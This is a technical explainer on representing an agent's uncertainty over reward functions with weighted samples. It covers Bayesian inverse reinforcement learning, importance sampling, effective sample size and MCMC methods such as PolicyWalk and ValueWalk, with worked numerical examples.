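# Approximating beliefs over reward functions with weighted samples in reinforcement learning

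## Why would an agent hold a belief over reward functions, and why can it not compute that belief exactly?

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns to act so that it collects as much numerical reward as it can. The reward function is the rule that assigns this reward, and for many real tasks nobody knows how to write a good one by hand. Researchers therefore have the agent infer it from people's demonstrations of the task, their choices between two recorded behaviours, or a rough reward function that a designer wrote. Many reward functions usually fit the same evidence, so the agent can hold a belief, meaning a probability distribution over which reward function is right. Outside a few special cases, nobody can compute this distribution exactly, so a common approach is to store a finite set of candidate reward functions with a weight on each.

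### States, actions, rewards and values

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a state s, say a position in a building, and picks an action a. The environment then moves it to a next state s′ with a probability that depends only on s and a. A policy π is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, and a trajectory is the sequence of states and actions that results. The reward function r assigns a number r(s, a) to each step, though some authors let it depend on the state alone, or on the next state as well. The return adds up the rewards along a trajectory and counts later ones for less:

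return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as the same reward received now.

The value V_π(s) is the average return from state s under policy π. The action value Q_π(s, a) is the average return when the agent takes action a first and follows π afterwards, so that

Q_π(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V_π(s′)],

where E is the average over possible next states. An optimal policy has the highest possible value in every state. Planning means finding such a policy and its Q, and in a large environment planning is slow.

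### Several rewards for one behaviour

In inverse reinforcement learning, the agent observes behaviour and has to infer the reward function behind it. This is difficult because several reward functions can explain the same behaviour, as Ramachandran and Amir (2007) illustrate in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* with a world of four states. The expert keeps heading for state s1, where its chosen action leads back to s1 with probability 0.4, to s2 with probability 0.3 and to s3 with probability 0.3. Every other action is deterministic. A high reward at s1 would explain why the expert keeps returning there, but so would a high reward at s2 or s3, because the action it takes at s1 may lead to either.

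If the expert acts optimally, watching it for longer will not show which of these explanations is correct. They do imply different behavior once the world changes. If somebody builds a door from s1 straight to s2, the agent should always use it under the second reward but never under the first.

Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). The simplest example is a reward function that is zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal. Multiplying a reward function by any positive number also leaves the optimal policy unchanged. So does potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward at each step, for any function Φ of the state. Along an infinite trajectory, the added terms cancel except for −Φ at the starting state, which no action can affect.

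Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what even infinite data cannot reveal about a reward function. Demonstrations from a standard noisy expert leave potential shaping undetermined. Noisy comparisons between fragments of trajectories fix the reward of every possible transition, but only if the noise has exactly the assumed form and the data cover every pair many times. Noiseless comparisons carry less information because they give only the order of two options, whereas a person's error rate also shows how far apart the options are in value. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) found that observing behaviour under the same reward with two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, also narrows the set of possible rewards.

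Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that for the standard models of behaviour the ambiguity does no harm as long as the agent uses the learned reward in the environment where it learned it, but that nobody can guarantee a safe transfer to a new environment. These results assume unlimited data. A real agent has only a handful of demonstrations or a few dozen answers, so it is uncertain about the reward even in the original environment. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give both the ambiguity and the limited data as reasons to distrust a single estimate. An agent that keeps several reward functions that explain the data can see where they recommend different actions, and can be careful there or ask.

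### Bayes' rule for rewards

To spread probability over reward functions, one needs a way to index them. Most of this literature uses linear rewards:

r_θ(s) = θ · φ(s)

The vector φ(s) lists features of the state, which for a car might be its speed, its distance from the lane centre and whether it has hit something. The vector θ gives each feature a positive or negative weight, so a short list of numbers specifies the reward function. The value of a policy is then also linear in θ. It equals θ · μ(π), where the feature expectations μ(π) are the average discounted totals of the features the policy collects. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that linearity does not reduce expressive power, since φ can be arbitrarily nonlinear. Chan and van der Schaar (2021), in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*,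 call the class very restrictive, because people must craft the features by hand. Both are right, so in practice the usefulness of the linear form depends on whether good features exist for the task. To deal with the ambiguity of scale, Brown and Niekum require the absolute values of the entries of θ to sum to one, which also rules out the all-zero reward.

The agent starts with a prior p(θ), its belief before any feedback. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior when nothing is known, and a Gaussian or Laplace prior when most states probably carry almost no reward. Feedback D then changes the belief by Bayes' rule:

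p(θ | D) = p(D | θ) p(θ) / Z, with Z = ∫ p(D | θ) p(θ) dθ

The left-hand side is the posterior, the belief after feedback. The factor p(D | θ) is the likelihood, the probability that the person would have behaved this way if θ were right. The number Z makes the posterior integrate to one.

For demonstrations the standard likelihood is a softmax over actions, also known as Boltzmann rationality:

P(a | s, θ) = exp(βQ_θ(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(βQ_θ(s, b))

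Here Q_θ is the value of an action under reward θ if the person acts optimally afterwards, and the sum runs over all actions b open to the person. One multiplies these probabilities over all observed state-action pairs. The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the person picks the better action. If the person has two actions whose Q-values differ by 1, they choose at random at β = 0, pick the better action with a probability of 73 per cent at β = 1, and pick it with a probability of more than 99 per cent at β = 5. β is hard to set in practice. Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*, found that too low a value can make a poorly fitting reward look more plausible than the true one, while too high a value traps the search at a local peak.

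For comparisons the usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) applies to a pair of trajectories A and B. With β written in, it is

P(A preferred to B | θ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[r_θ(A) − r_θ(B)])),

where r_θ(A) is the sum of rewards along A. Doubling θ and halving β gives the same probabilities, so comparisons alone cannot tell a reliable person with mild preferences from an erratic one with strong preferences.

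For example, suppose there are only two candidates, θ₁ and θ₂, equally probable at first, with β = 1. Trajectory A is worth 2 more than B under θ₁ and 1 less under θ₂. If the person picks A, the likelihood of that choice is 0.88 under θ₁ and 0.27 under θ₂. Z is the average of the two, 0.57, so the belief in θ₁ rises from 0.5 to 0.77. This posterior then serves as the prior for the next answer, as in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021).

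Even an exactly computed posterior is only as good as its model of the person. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, object to scoring a piece of behaviour by its summed reward alone. In a task that deducts one point per step, two steps toward the goal and two steps away from it have the same sum, so the standard model predicts that a person is equally likely to prefer either. Knox and colleagues propose scoring each piece by its regret, meaning how far its actions fall short of optimal ones, and their model predicted real people's choices better. For learning from demonstrations, Skalse and Abate prove that even a mild error in the assumed discount factor can produce a very large error in the inferred reward.

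### One uncertain person, or many people who differ

Bayes' rule as written above also assumes that one θ produced all the feedback. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) notes that many methods for learning from demonstrations make this assumption without stating it. The assumption is easy to miss because uncertainty about one person and disagreement among many people can both look like a spread of probability over reward functions.

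Suppose a hundred people each compare A with B, and half strongly prefer A while half strongly prefer B. Under the Bradley-Terry model with β = 1, a single θ can explain this 50–50 split only if A and B have about the same reward. With a flat prior, the posterior for the difference in reward centres on zero with a standard deviation of only about 0.2. The agent becomes confident that "the person" is indifferent, although all hundred people have a strong preference. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026) describes the outcome as "an average that represents nobody", and instead sorts the demonstrations into clusters, each with its own reward, without fixing the number of clusters beforehand.

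More answers from one person tend to reduce the uncertainty about that person, as far as the kind of feedback allows. More answers from a divided population give a sharper estimate of how many people are on each side, but they don't resolve the disagreement. If a belief assigns 0.3 to a candidate, that is the probability that the candidate is the right reward, not the share of people who hold it. An agent that has to serve everyone in a divided population also needs some rule for weighing their interests, which Bayes' rule does not supply.

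### Why the integral is out of reach

In the toy case Z had two terms. With continuous θ it is an integral over every possible reward function, and neither standard likelihood gives it a closed form in general. The direct numerical method is to sum over a grid of θ values. With 10 features and 20 grid values for each, the grid has 20¹⁰ points, about ten trillion. For comparisons, each likelihood takes only a few multiplications. Even at a microsecond per point, the sum would take around four months, and each extra feature would multiply that by 20. A separate reward for each cell of a ten-by-ten map means 100 dimensions and 20¹⁰⁰ grid points, too many for any computer to evaluate.

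The belief is even harder to compute from demonstrations, because their likelihood contains Q_θ. To evaluate it at a single θ, the agent has to solve the whole decision problem for that reward. At an optimistic one millisecond per solution, the same ten trillion points would take over 300 years. Methods that visit only a small selection of points still have to solve a decision problem at each one. Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024) write in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the original approach may require solving thousands of planning problems for one inference. The regret model of Knox and colleagues fits people better but also uses optimal values, so learning from comparisons with it again requires some of this planning.

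Some kinds of feedback put a second integral inside the likelihood. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), the evidence is a reward function that a designer wrote by hand. To judge how probable that choice was under a given θ, the agent must compare it with all the other rewards the designer might have written, and with the behaviour each would have led to. Statisticians call such a posterior doubly intractable. *Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions* (2023) addresses the same problem for a robot whose human teacher could have given any of a continuum of inputs. Earlier work had ignored the inner integral, estimated it from samples, or replaced it with the maximum trajectory reward.

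Z cancels in the ratio of the posterior at two values of θ, so an agent can compute how much more probable one candidate is than another without knowing the absolute probability of either.

### What an agent can store instead

The simplest substitute is a single reward function, either the peak of the posterior or its mean, but both discard the agent's uncertainty. Ramachandran and Amir warn that the posterior typically has several peaks, in which case the highest one represents it badly. The mean can fall between peaks, on a reward function that fits the evidence poorly. It can also be undefined. Topper and colleagues infer history-dependent rewards in the form of small finite-state machines, and they search for the peak because it is unclear what averaging two such machines would mean.

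A grid represents both the uncertainty and the shape of the posterior. It is a sensible choice for two or three features but, by the arithmetic above, impractical for ten.

Gaussian approximations store a mean and a covariance matrix, so they are compact and quick to update. For each answer, *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) replaces the Bradley-Terry curve with a straight line near the current estimate, then updates the Gaussian with a Kalman filter, a standard recursive estimator. The curve is steepest where the two trajectories look equally good and almost flat where one looks far better, so if the filter's noise setting stays fixed, an answer that contradicts a confident estimate will barely change that estimate, even though such an answer is strong evidence under the exact likelihood. The 2026 method of Bajgar and colleagues instead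 fits a Gaussian over action values, which avoids the repeated planning, and it can learn from raw pixels in two Atari games. It needs further approximations because the maximum of several Gaussian quantities is not Gaussian. A single Gaussian also has only one peak, so in the four-state world it would have to center on one of the three explanations or spread across all of them.

A sample-based approximation does not require the posterior to have a particular shape. The agent keeps a finite set of reward functions, with more samples or larger weights where the posterior is high. If the posterior has three peaks, the approximation can preserve all three, provided that some samples land on each. Sampling loses some precision and coverage, because two runs give different sets and a region of plausible rewards may receive no samples. When the agent learns from demonstrations, each new candidate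 also usually requires a round of planning. Some designs are mixed. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) uses an ensemble of reward models to measure uncertainty during querying and a single linear fit for the final reward.

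## How does a weighted set of samples stand in for the belief?

The agent stores N reward samples θ₁, …, θ_N, also called particles, with non-negative weights w₁, …, w_N that sum to one. It then acts as if only these N reward functions were possible:

p(θ | D) ≈ Σ w_i δ(θ − θ_i)

Here δ(θ − θ_i) is a point mass, meaning one unit of probability entirely at θ_i. *Importance Sampling* (2015) calls the weighted set of samples by its common name, a particle approximation.

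As a picture of the posterior this is crude, because it gives zero probability to every reward function between the samples. But an agent rarely needs the posterior density for its own sake. Gupta (2025), in *Autonomous Robotics*, a lecture on how robots locate themselves, points out that people typically use a belief to compute averages, such as a mean position, a probability of collision or an expected cost. For any function f of the reward parameters, the average is

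E[f(θ)] = ∫ f(θ) p(θ | D) dθ ≈ ∫ f(θ) Σ w_i δ(θ − θ_i) dθ = Σ w_i f(θ_i)

The last step holds because the integral of f against a point mass at θ_i is f(θ_i). The agent evaluates f once for each sample, multiplies each value by the sample's weight and adds the results. If f is the value of an optimal policy, each evaluation requires planning, but planning N times is feasible where computing the full integral is not.

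Each particle here is a complete reward function, and a high weight means that the function explains the person's feedback well. In *Optimality Guarantees for Particle Belief Approximation of POMDPs* (Lim, Becker and colleagues, 2022), by contrast, a particle is a possible state of the world, and in *Discriminative Particle Filter Reinforcement Learning for Complex Partial Observations* (Ma, Karkus and colleagues, 2020), it is a vector of learned hidden variables. In methods that steer text or image generation, a particle is a partly generated text or image, and a high weight means that it looks promising so far. Unlike the particles in robot localisation, reward samples don't change when the robot moves, so the agent can skip the step that moves every particle forward in time.

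### Reading quantities off the set

Suppose a delivery robot can cross a lawn (plan A) or go around it (plan B). Crossing saves time, which adds 3 to the return. The robot is unsure how much the owner minds it crossing the lawn, so it holds four reward samples, each with weight 0.25, in which the penalty for crossing is 1, 2, 3 and 4. The return of A minus that of B is therefore +2, +1, 0 and −1.

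To find the mean reward for crossing, the robot takes f to be that reward and gets −2.5. If rewards are linear, it can average the parameter vectors once, θ̄ = Σ w_i θ_i, and use θ̄ to compute the mean reward of any state. The mean advantage of plan A is 0.5. To measure the spread, the robot averages the squared distance from the mean, which gives a variance of 1.25 and a standard deviation of 1.12. To find the probability that A beats B, it sets f to 1 where A has the higher return and 0 elsewhere, so the average is the total weight of the samples that favour A. That weight is 0.5. Samples where the plans tie have a weight of 0.25, and samples that favour B have the other 0.25. *QUIVER* (Burnat, 2026), a method for engineering design with several competing objectives, uses the same calculation to estimate the share of belief that favours one design over another.

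*ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (Mirenzi and Admoni, 2026) represents a robot's belief as weighted reward vectors of length one. After a single comparison from an error-free teacher, the mean of these vectors can point exactly along the true reward while half of all directions remain possible. The length of the mean reflects this uncertainty, since vectors that point in different directions partly cancel. With ten features and a uniform prior, the length would be about 0.26 after that comparison, against 1 for a belief concentrated on one vector. Mirenzi and Admoni therefore measure progress with the mean without rescaling it to length one, instead of using its direction alone.

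### Importance sampling

If the agent could draw its samples straight from the posterior, equal weights of 1/N would be correct. Usually it can't, so it draws them from some other distribution q, called the proposal, and uses the weights to correct for the difference. This is importance sampling. It starts by multiplying and dividing by q inside the integral:

E[f(θ)] = ∫ f(θ) [p(θ | D) / q(θ)] q(θ) dθ

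The right-hand side is an average under q of f times a ratio, the importance weight. With samples θ_i from q, the agent can estimate it as

(1/N) Σ f(θ_i) p(θ_i | D) / q(θ_i)

Samples get smaller weights in regions that are sampled too often under q, relative to the target distribution, and larger weights in regions that are sampled too rarely. Weighting cannot correct for a region where q has zero probability, because no samples come from it. In *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs*, Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2014) require q to give some probability to every region where the target distribution does.

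The posterior still contains the unknown constant Z. The agent can, however, compute the ratio without Z:

u_i = p(D | θ_i) p(θ_i) / q(θ_i)

Each u_i is Z times the importance weight. The importance weights average to 1 under q, because the posterior integrates to one, so the u_i average to Z. The agent can therefore divide by their sum:

w_i = u_i / Σ_j u_j

Z multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator, so it cancels. The estimate is then Σ w_i f(θ_i), the same weighted sum as before.

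The simplest proposal distribution is the prior, which then also cancels, so u_i is the likelihood. Burnat draws the initial preference vectors from a prior and multiplies their weights by the likelihood of each response. *Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences* (2026) also starts from prior samples and reweights them by people's answers.

Now suppose the robot drew its four samples from the prior and asks the owner to choose between the two plans. The owner prefers A. With β = 1, the Bradley-Terry likelihood of that answer is 1 / (1 + exp(−difference)):

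| Lawn penalty | Return of A minus B | Old weight | Likelihood of the answer | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2 | 0.25 | 0.881 | 0.370 |
| 2 | +1 | 0.25 | 0.731 | 0.307 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.500 | 0.210 |
| 4 | −1 | 0.25 | 0.269 | 0.113 |

The likelihoods sum to 2.381, and each new weight is a likelihood divided by that sum. The mean reward for crossing the lawn rises from −2.5 to −2.07, and the mean advantage of A rises from 0.5 to 0.93. The standard deviation falls only from 1.12 to 1.01, because one noisy answer doesn't rule out any of the samples. The probability that A is better rises from 0.5 to 0.68, and the probability that B is better falls from 0.25 to 0.11. The average likelihood, 0.595, is the estimate of Z, so the robot should have given this answer a probability of about 60 per cent before hearing it.

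When the old weights are unequal, each new weight is proportional to the old weight times the likelihood, and the same update applies after each later answer. In Gupta's example, three particles start with weights of 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25, and an observation has likelihoods of 0.02, 0.20 and 0.08 under them. The new weights are 0.125, 0.625 and 0.250, so the first particle goes from heaviest to lightest.

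### Bias and variance of the normalised estimate

Dividing by the sum makes the estimate slightly biased, because the average of a ratio is not in general the ratio of the averages. With only one sample, for example, the weight is 1 whatever the sample's likelihood, so on average the estimate equals the mean under q, as if there had been no feedback.

In the two-candidate case of the previous section, the exact belief in θ₁ after the answer was 0.77. If the agent draws samples from the prior instead of listing both candidates, its average estimate over many runs is 0.50 with one sample, 0.63 with two and 0.75 with ten. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, note that this bias typically shrinks as 1/N, whereas the random error shrinks only as 1/√N. The bias therefore hardly matters with many samples, but it may be considerable with a few dozen.

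According to *A First Course in Monte Carlo Methods* (2024), the normalised estimate can still have a smaller variance than both the unnormalised estimate and one from direct sampling of the target. For example, if f is the same for every reward function, the normalised estimate is exactly right, while the unnormalised one varies with the weights.

The variance can also be very large. *Large Language Bayes* (2025) states the standard result for large N:

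variance ≈ (1/N) E_q[(p/q)² (f − μ)²]

Here p is the posterior, μ is the true average of f, and E_q is an average over draws from q. Because the ratio p/q is squared, the variance becomes very large when q has low density in a region where the posterior does not. If both distributions are Gaussian with the same centre, the expression becomes infinite once the standard deviation of q is below about 0.71 times that of the posterior, and the error no longer shrinks at the usual 1/√N rate. In most runs no sample lands in the poorly covered tail and the estimate looks stable, but occasionally one does and receives almost all the weight. An agent that samples from a narrow Gaussian around its best guess runs this risk, so it is safer to make the proposal too wide than too narrow.

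If the proposal is the prior and the human chooses from a finite set of options, the likelihood is a probability and cannot exceed 1. The ratio therefore cannot exceed 1/Z, and the expression stays finite for any bounded f. Lim and colleagues prove that when the ratio is bounded, the chance of missing the true average by more than a fixed margin falls exponentially with N once N is large enough. But the bound can be very large. If each of twenty answers had probability one half given the earlier ones, 1/Z is about a million.

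A standard measure of the mismatch is the chi-square divergence, χ² = E_q[(p/q)²] − 1, which is zero when the two distributions agree. *Context-aware surrogate modeling for balancing approximation and sampling costs* (2020) quotes a bound on the mean squared error of the normalised estimate:

mean squared error ≤ 4 (max |f|)² (1 + χ²) / N

The squared error can never exceed 4 (max |f|)², so the bound is useful only when N is larger than 1 + χ². Each added feature can multiply 1 + χ². If the prior and posterior are Gaussians with the same centre and the posterior is half as wide, 1 + χ² is 1.51 for one feature and about 62 for ten independent features.

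### Effective sample size

In practice the agent doesn't know χ², but it can see how uneven its weights are. The effective sample size turns this unevenness into a number of samples. Suppose the weights are fixed and the values f(θ_i) are independent, each with variance σ². Then

variance of Σ w_i f(θ_i) = σ² Σ w_i²

A plain average of n such values has variance σ²/n. The two are equal when

n = 1 / Σ w_i²

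This is the effective sample size, which equals N when all the weights are equal and 1 when a single sample has all the weight. In the lawn example, the squared weights sum to 0.137 + 0.094 + 0.044 + 0.013 = 0.288, so the four samples are equivalent to 1/0.288 = 3.47 equally weighted ones.

The shortcut assumes fixed weights, but in importance sampling the weights are random and depend on the same θ_i as f does. A more careful derivation starts from the large-sample variance above. An average under q of (p/q)² (f − μ)² is the same as an average under the posterior of (p/q) (f − μ)². If the ratio and the squared deviation are uncorrelated under the posterior, this splits into a product:

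E_p[(p/q) (f − μ)²] ≈ E_p[p/q] × (variance of f) = (1 + χ²) × (variance of f)

The samples then give the same variance as N / (1 + χ²) direct draws from the posterior. If we estimate 1 + χ² from the samples as N Σ w_i², this number of draws is again 1 / Σ w_i².

Elvira and colleagues trace the approximation to a 1992 technical report by Kong. They estimate that thousands of publications use the formula, but they could not find the last steps of its derivation in any published article. They object that the splitting step removes f from the formula, even though the quality of an importance-sampling estimate depends on which f the agent wants to average. In their view, the most harmful flaw is that the result can never exceed N. Importance sampling therefore never looks better than direct draws from the posterior, even when a well-chosen proposal makes it better.

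The formula's error is easy to calculate for Gaussians. Suppose the posterior has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the agent is estimating the mean. If q has the same width but is centred two standard deviations away, the formula overstates the true effective sample size fivefold for large N. If q has the right centre but is 1.5 times as wide, the formula gives 0.83N, but the samples estimate the mean as accurately as 1.29N direct draws, because extreme values are informative about a mean. Elvira and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations and conclude that even a low effective sample size does not prove that the estimate is bad.

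They also suggest a version that accounts for f by replacing each weight with w_i |f(θ_i)|, rescaled to sum to one. For the mean advantage of plan A, this gives 2.1 instead of 3.47, mostly because the sample with a difference of +2 dominates the sum.

### What the effective sample size fails to detect

The formula for effective sample size uses only the weights and ignores where the samples are. In the four-state world of the previous section, a high reward at s1, s2 or s3 could explain the expert's behaviour. Suppose all the agent's samples lie near the explanation with a high reward at s1. They explain the demonstrations about equally well, so their weights are nearly equal and the effective sample size is close to N. But the agent gives zero probability to the other two explanations, and reweighting can't restore them because they have no samples to reweight. Resampling, which copies samples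 in proportion to their weights, resets the effective sample size to N even if all N samples are copies of one reward function.

A set of samples can also have the maximum effective sample size when every sample is wrong. If all four lawn penalties had been 8, then under each sample plan A would have been worse by 5 and the owner's answer would have had a likelihood of 0.0067. After normalising, each weight would have been 0.25 and the effective sample size would have been 4. The average likelihood before normalising does show the problem, because it would have been 0.0067 instead of 0.595, so agents should record it too. A run of very low values means that the samples are in the wrong place or that the model of the human is wrong.

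The effective sample size cannot fall below 1, so it does not indicate when the variance formula becomes infinite. Owen (2018) lists infinite variance among the basic hazards of importance sampling in *Monte Carlo*.

Estimates of rare events can be poor even when the samples come from exactly the right distribution. Elvira and colleagues use a standard normal as both target and proposal, so all the weights are equal, and estimate the probability that a draw falls beyond some distance from the centre. As that distance grows, the relative error grows without limit, but the effective sample size stays at N, the number of samples. For an agent with uncertain rewards, the rare event might be that a plan is disastrous. If the reward functions that make it disastrous hold 1 per cent of the belief's probability, a hundred exact posterior samples have a 37 per cent chance of including none of them,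 in which case the agent would estimate the risk as zero despite an effective sample size of 100.

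## Where do the reward samples come from?

The simplest source is the prior. The agent draws N reward functions independently from p(θ) and weights each by the likelihood of the feedback. Because the draws don't depend on the feedback, the agent can do the planning for all of them before it meets the human. This method is enough when the evidence is weak, as with the owner's single answer about the lawn.

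Drawing samples from the prior fails once the feedback is informative. Suppose the feedback narrows the plausible range of each feature's weight to a tenth of what the prior allowed. With two features, about 10 out of 1,000 draws land in the plausible region. With ten features, that region holds one ten-billionth of the prior, so the agent would need around ten billion draws to expect one there. If the feedback consists of demonstrations, the agent would also spend nearly all of its planning on reward functions that don't fit.

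It is more efficient to look for samples where the posterior is high. The agent doesn't know in advance where that is, but Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) can find it using only ratios of posterior probabilities.

### A random walk over reward functions

MCMC produces samples by a random walk. From the current reward function θ, the algorithm proposes a nearby one, θ′, and accepts it with probability

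min{1, p(θ′ | D) / p(θ | D)}

If the sampler accepts the proposed θ′, θ′ becomes the next sample; otherwise, the sampler counts the current θ again. The unknown constant Z cancels in the acceptance ratio.

In the lawn example, suppose the owner has chosen plan A and the robot walks over the penalties 1, 2, 3 and 4, proposing a step up or down with equal probability. A move from penalty 2 to penalty 3 lowers the likelihood from 0.731 to 0.500, so the robot accepts it with probability 0.500/0.731 = 0.68. It always accepts the move back. The two moves happen equally often when the robot spends 1.46 times as long at 2 as at 3, which is the ratio of their posterior probabilities. Over many steps, it visits the four penalties in the proportions 0.370, 0.307, 0.210 and 0.113, which match the importance sampling weights. Each stored sample now has weight 1/N, and a more probable penalty is stored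 more often instead of getting a larger weight.

Ramachandran and Amir applied such a walk to demonstrations in an algorithm they call PolicyWalk. A reward function is a vector with one number per state, and the walk moves on a grid of such vectors:

1. Start at a random reward vector and solve its decision problem, which gives an optimal policy π.
2. Pick a neighbouring reward vector at random.
3. Compute the Q-values of the old policy π under the new reward. For a fixed policy this only means solving linear equations.
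4. If some other action now beats π's choice in any state, π is no longer optimal. Repair it by policy iteration, a standard planning method that alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it.
5. Accept or reject the new reward by the rule above.

Neighbouring rewards usually have similar optimal policies, so the repair in step 4 tends to take only a few rounds. This reduces the computation for each proposal, but the agent still has to solve one decision problem per proposal.

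Ramachandran and Amir tested the method on random decision problems with 10 to 1,000 states. They simulated two imperfect experts, a learner kept from fully converging and a planner that looked ahead slightly fewer steps than the task's time horizon. The samples gave more accurate reward estimates, and policies that lost less value, than Ng and Russell's earlier method, which returns a single reward function. For one problem with 16 states, they also plotted sampled rewards against rewards that had actually produced the same trajectory. The two sets of points looked similar, although the plot covers only two of the 16 states.

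Even a perfect sampler can give misleading reward samples if its model of the human is wrong, because it draws from the posterior under that model. Cundy and Filan (2018), in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used a sampler based on PolicyWalk to explore about 6.7 million candidate reward functions for a simulated taxi driver on a five-by-five grid. The driver relied on familiar routes instead of planning each move. Inference failed to recover the reward accurately with a standard model, in which the driver chooses among single moves, but succeeded when the model included the familiar routes.

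### Burn-in, correlated samples and cost

The walk starts at an arbitrary reward function, which may fit the evidence badly. The first samples reflect that start, so users discard them, a practice called burn-in or warm-up. For a uniform prior, Ramachandran and Amir prove that PolicyWalk gets within ε of the posterior in a number of steps that grows as n² log(1/ε), where n is the number of states. The proof requires rewards no larger than a constant divided by n. They consider this harmless because scaling the rewards back up afterwards doesn't change the optimal policy.

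The condition does matter for the inference itself, because dividing all rewards by n has the same effect on the likelihood as dividing the rationality parameter β by n. The guarantee therefore covers only increasingly noisy experts as the problem grows. If the rewards and β keep their scale, the same argument gives a bound that grows exponentially with n.

In practice, people run several walks from different starting points and compare the variation between walks with the variation within each. A common statistic for this, R̂, is close to 1 when the walks produce similar samples. It can mislead when the posterior has several peaks, as in the four-state world of the first section. If every walk stays near the explanation with a high reward at s1, R̂ can be close to 1 even though the samples miss the other two explanations.

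Successive samples are also nearly the same, since each is a small step from the last. If neighbouring samples have correlation ρ, and the correlation fades geometrically with distance along the walk, N samples estimate a mean about as well as N(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ) independent ones. At ρ = 0.99, a million samples are about as useful as 5,000 independent ones. Statisticians also call this number an effective sample size, but it is different from 1/Σw_i², which would be a million here because all the weights are equal. Longer steps reduce the correlation, but more of them end in improbable regions, so the algorithm rejects more proposals.

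In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) infer what a person wants from how she left her surroundings, such as a vase still intact in the middle of a room. They wrote a sampler for the posterior over reward functions, but found it "relatively noisy and slow" and used a single best-fitting reward function instead.

### ValueWalk: from values back to rewards

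PolicyWalk starts with a reward and plans to find the Q-values. In 2024, Bajgar and colleagues reversed the calculation in a method called ValueWalk, which proposes Q-values and works out the reward that would produce them:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ E[max_b Q(s′, b)]

Calculating rewards from Q-values requires no planning, because the Q-values already show the best action in every state. Suppose γ = 0.9 and Q(s, a) = 5, and the action leads with equal probability to two states whose best actions have Q-values of 4 and 6. The average of these is 5, so the reward is 5 − 0.9 × 5 = 0.5.

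At each step, ValueWalk computes the likelihood from the proposed Q-values and the prior from the rewards they imply. The change of variables also requires a correction factor, the determinant of the matrix that converts Q-values into rewards, because a region of Q-values may correspond to a larger or smaller region of rewards. Bajgar and colleagues found that omitting this factor hardly changed the samples.

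ValueWalk replaces the maximum with a softmax so that the whole calculation has a gradient. With the gradient, it can run Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which moves the current sample like a ball rolling over the posterior. The proposals are far from the current sample but still plausible, so successive samples are less correlated and few proposals are rejected.

Bajgar and colleagues measured the seconds of computing per effective sample, in the sense that corrects for correlation, on three square grid worlds:

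| Method | 9 states | 36 states | 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.00 | 246.43 |
| PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian proposals | 0.80 | 4.18 | 18.44 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

For 144 states, PolicyWalk would take about 68 hours to produce a thousand effective samples, and ValueWalk would take about 13 minutes. Better proposals account for a 13-fold speedup, and walking over values accounts for a further 24-fold speedup.

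On the smallest grid, the expert's goal has a reward of 10 and an unsafe cell has a reward of −30. Given 50 demonstrated steps, a million PolicyWalk samples and a thousand ValueWalk samples produced distributions with no statistically detectable difference. In some samples the goal has a mildly negative reward, but only when other cells have negative rewards too. Reaching the goal ends the episode, so an expert would also head there to escape negative rewards elsewhere.

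A set of samples preserves such links between rewards. AVRIL, Chan and van der Schaar's method, fits a normal distribution to the reward around a single estimate of the Q-values. It gave much narrower distributions for some cells and assigned extremely low probability to the true rewards of both the goal and the unsafe cell.

For continuous states, ValueWalk samples the parameters of a function that approximates Q. Bajgar and colleagues tested this version on three simulated control tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a double pendulum and landing a spacecraft. With 15 demonstrations, both ValueWalk and AVRIL came close to the expert's performance, but ValueWalk needed fewer demonstrations to reach that level. ValueWalk took 2 to 19 hours on one graphics processor, while AVRIL took 1 to 5 minutes.

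These scores are better evidence for the sampled values than for the sampled rewards, because the agent took the action with the highest median Q-value and never planned with a sampled reward. In continuous spaces, the method computes rewards only at chosen state-action pairs, so the user has to fit another model to those points to get a complete reward function.

### Bayesian REX: comparisons and frozen features

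Computing the likelihood requires planning only because demonstrations depend on optimal values. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) avoids planning by learning from ranked demonstrations. In its method, Bayesian Reward Extrapolation (Bayesian REX), the likelihood is the product of the Bradley-Terry probabilities for all pairs in which a person or an automatic ranking puts one trajectory above another. The agent evaluates this likelihood by adding up predicted rewards along trajectories it has already recorded, so it needs neither a planner nor further access to the environment.

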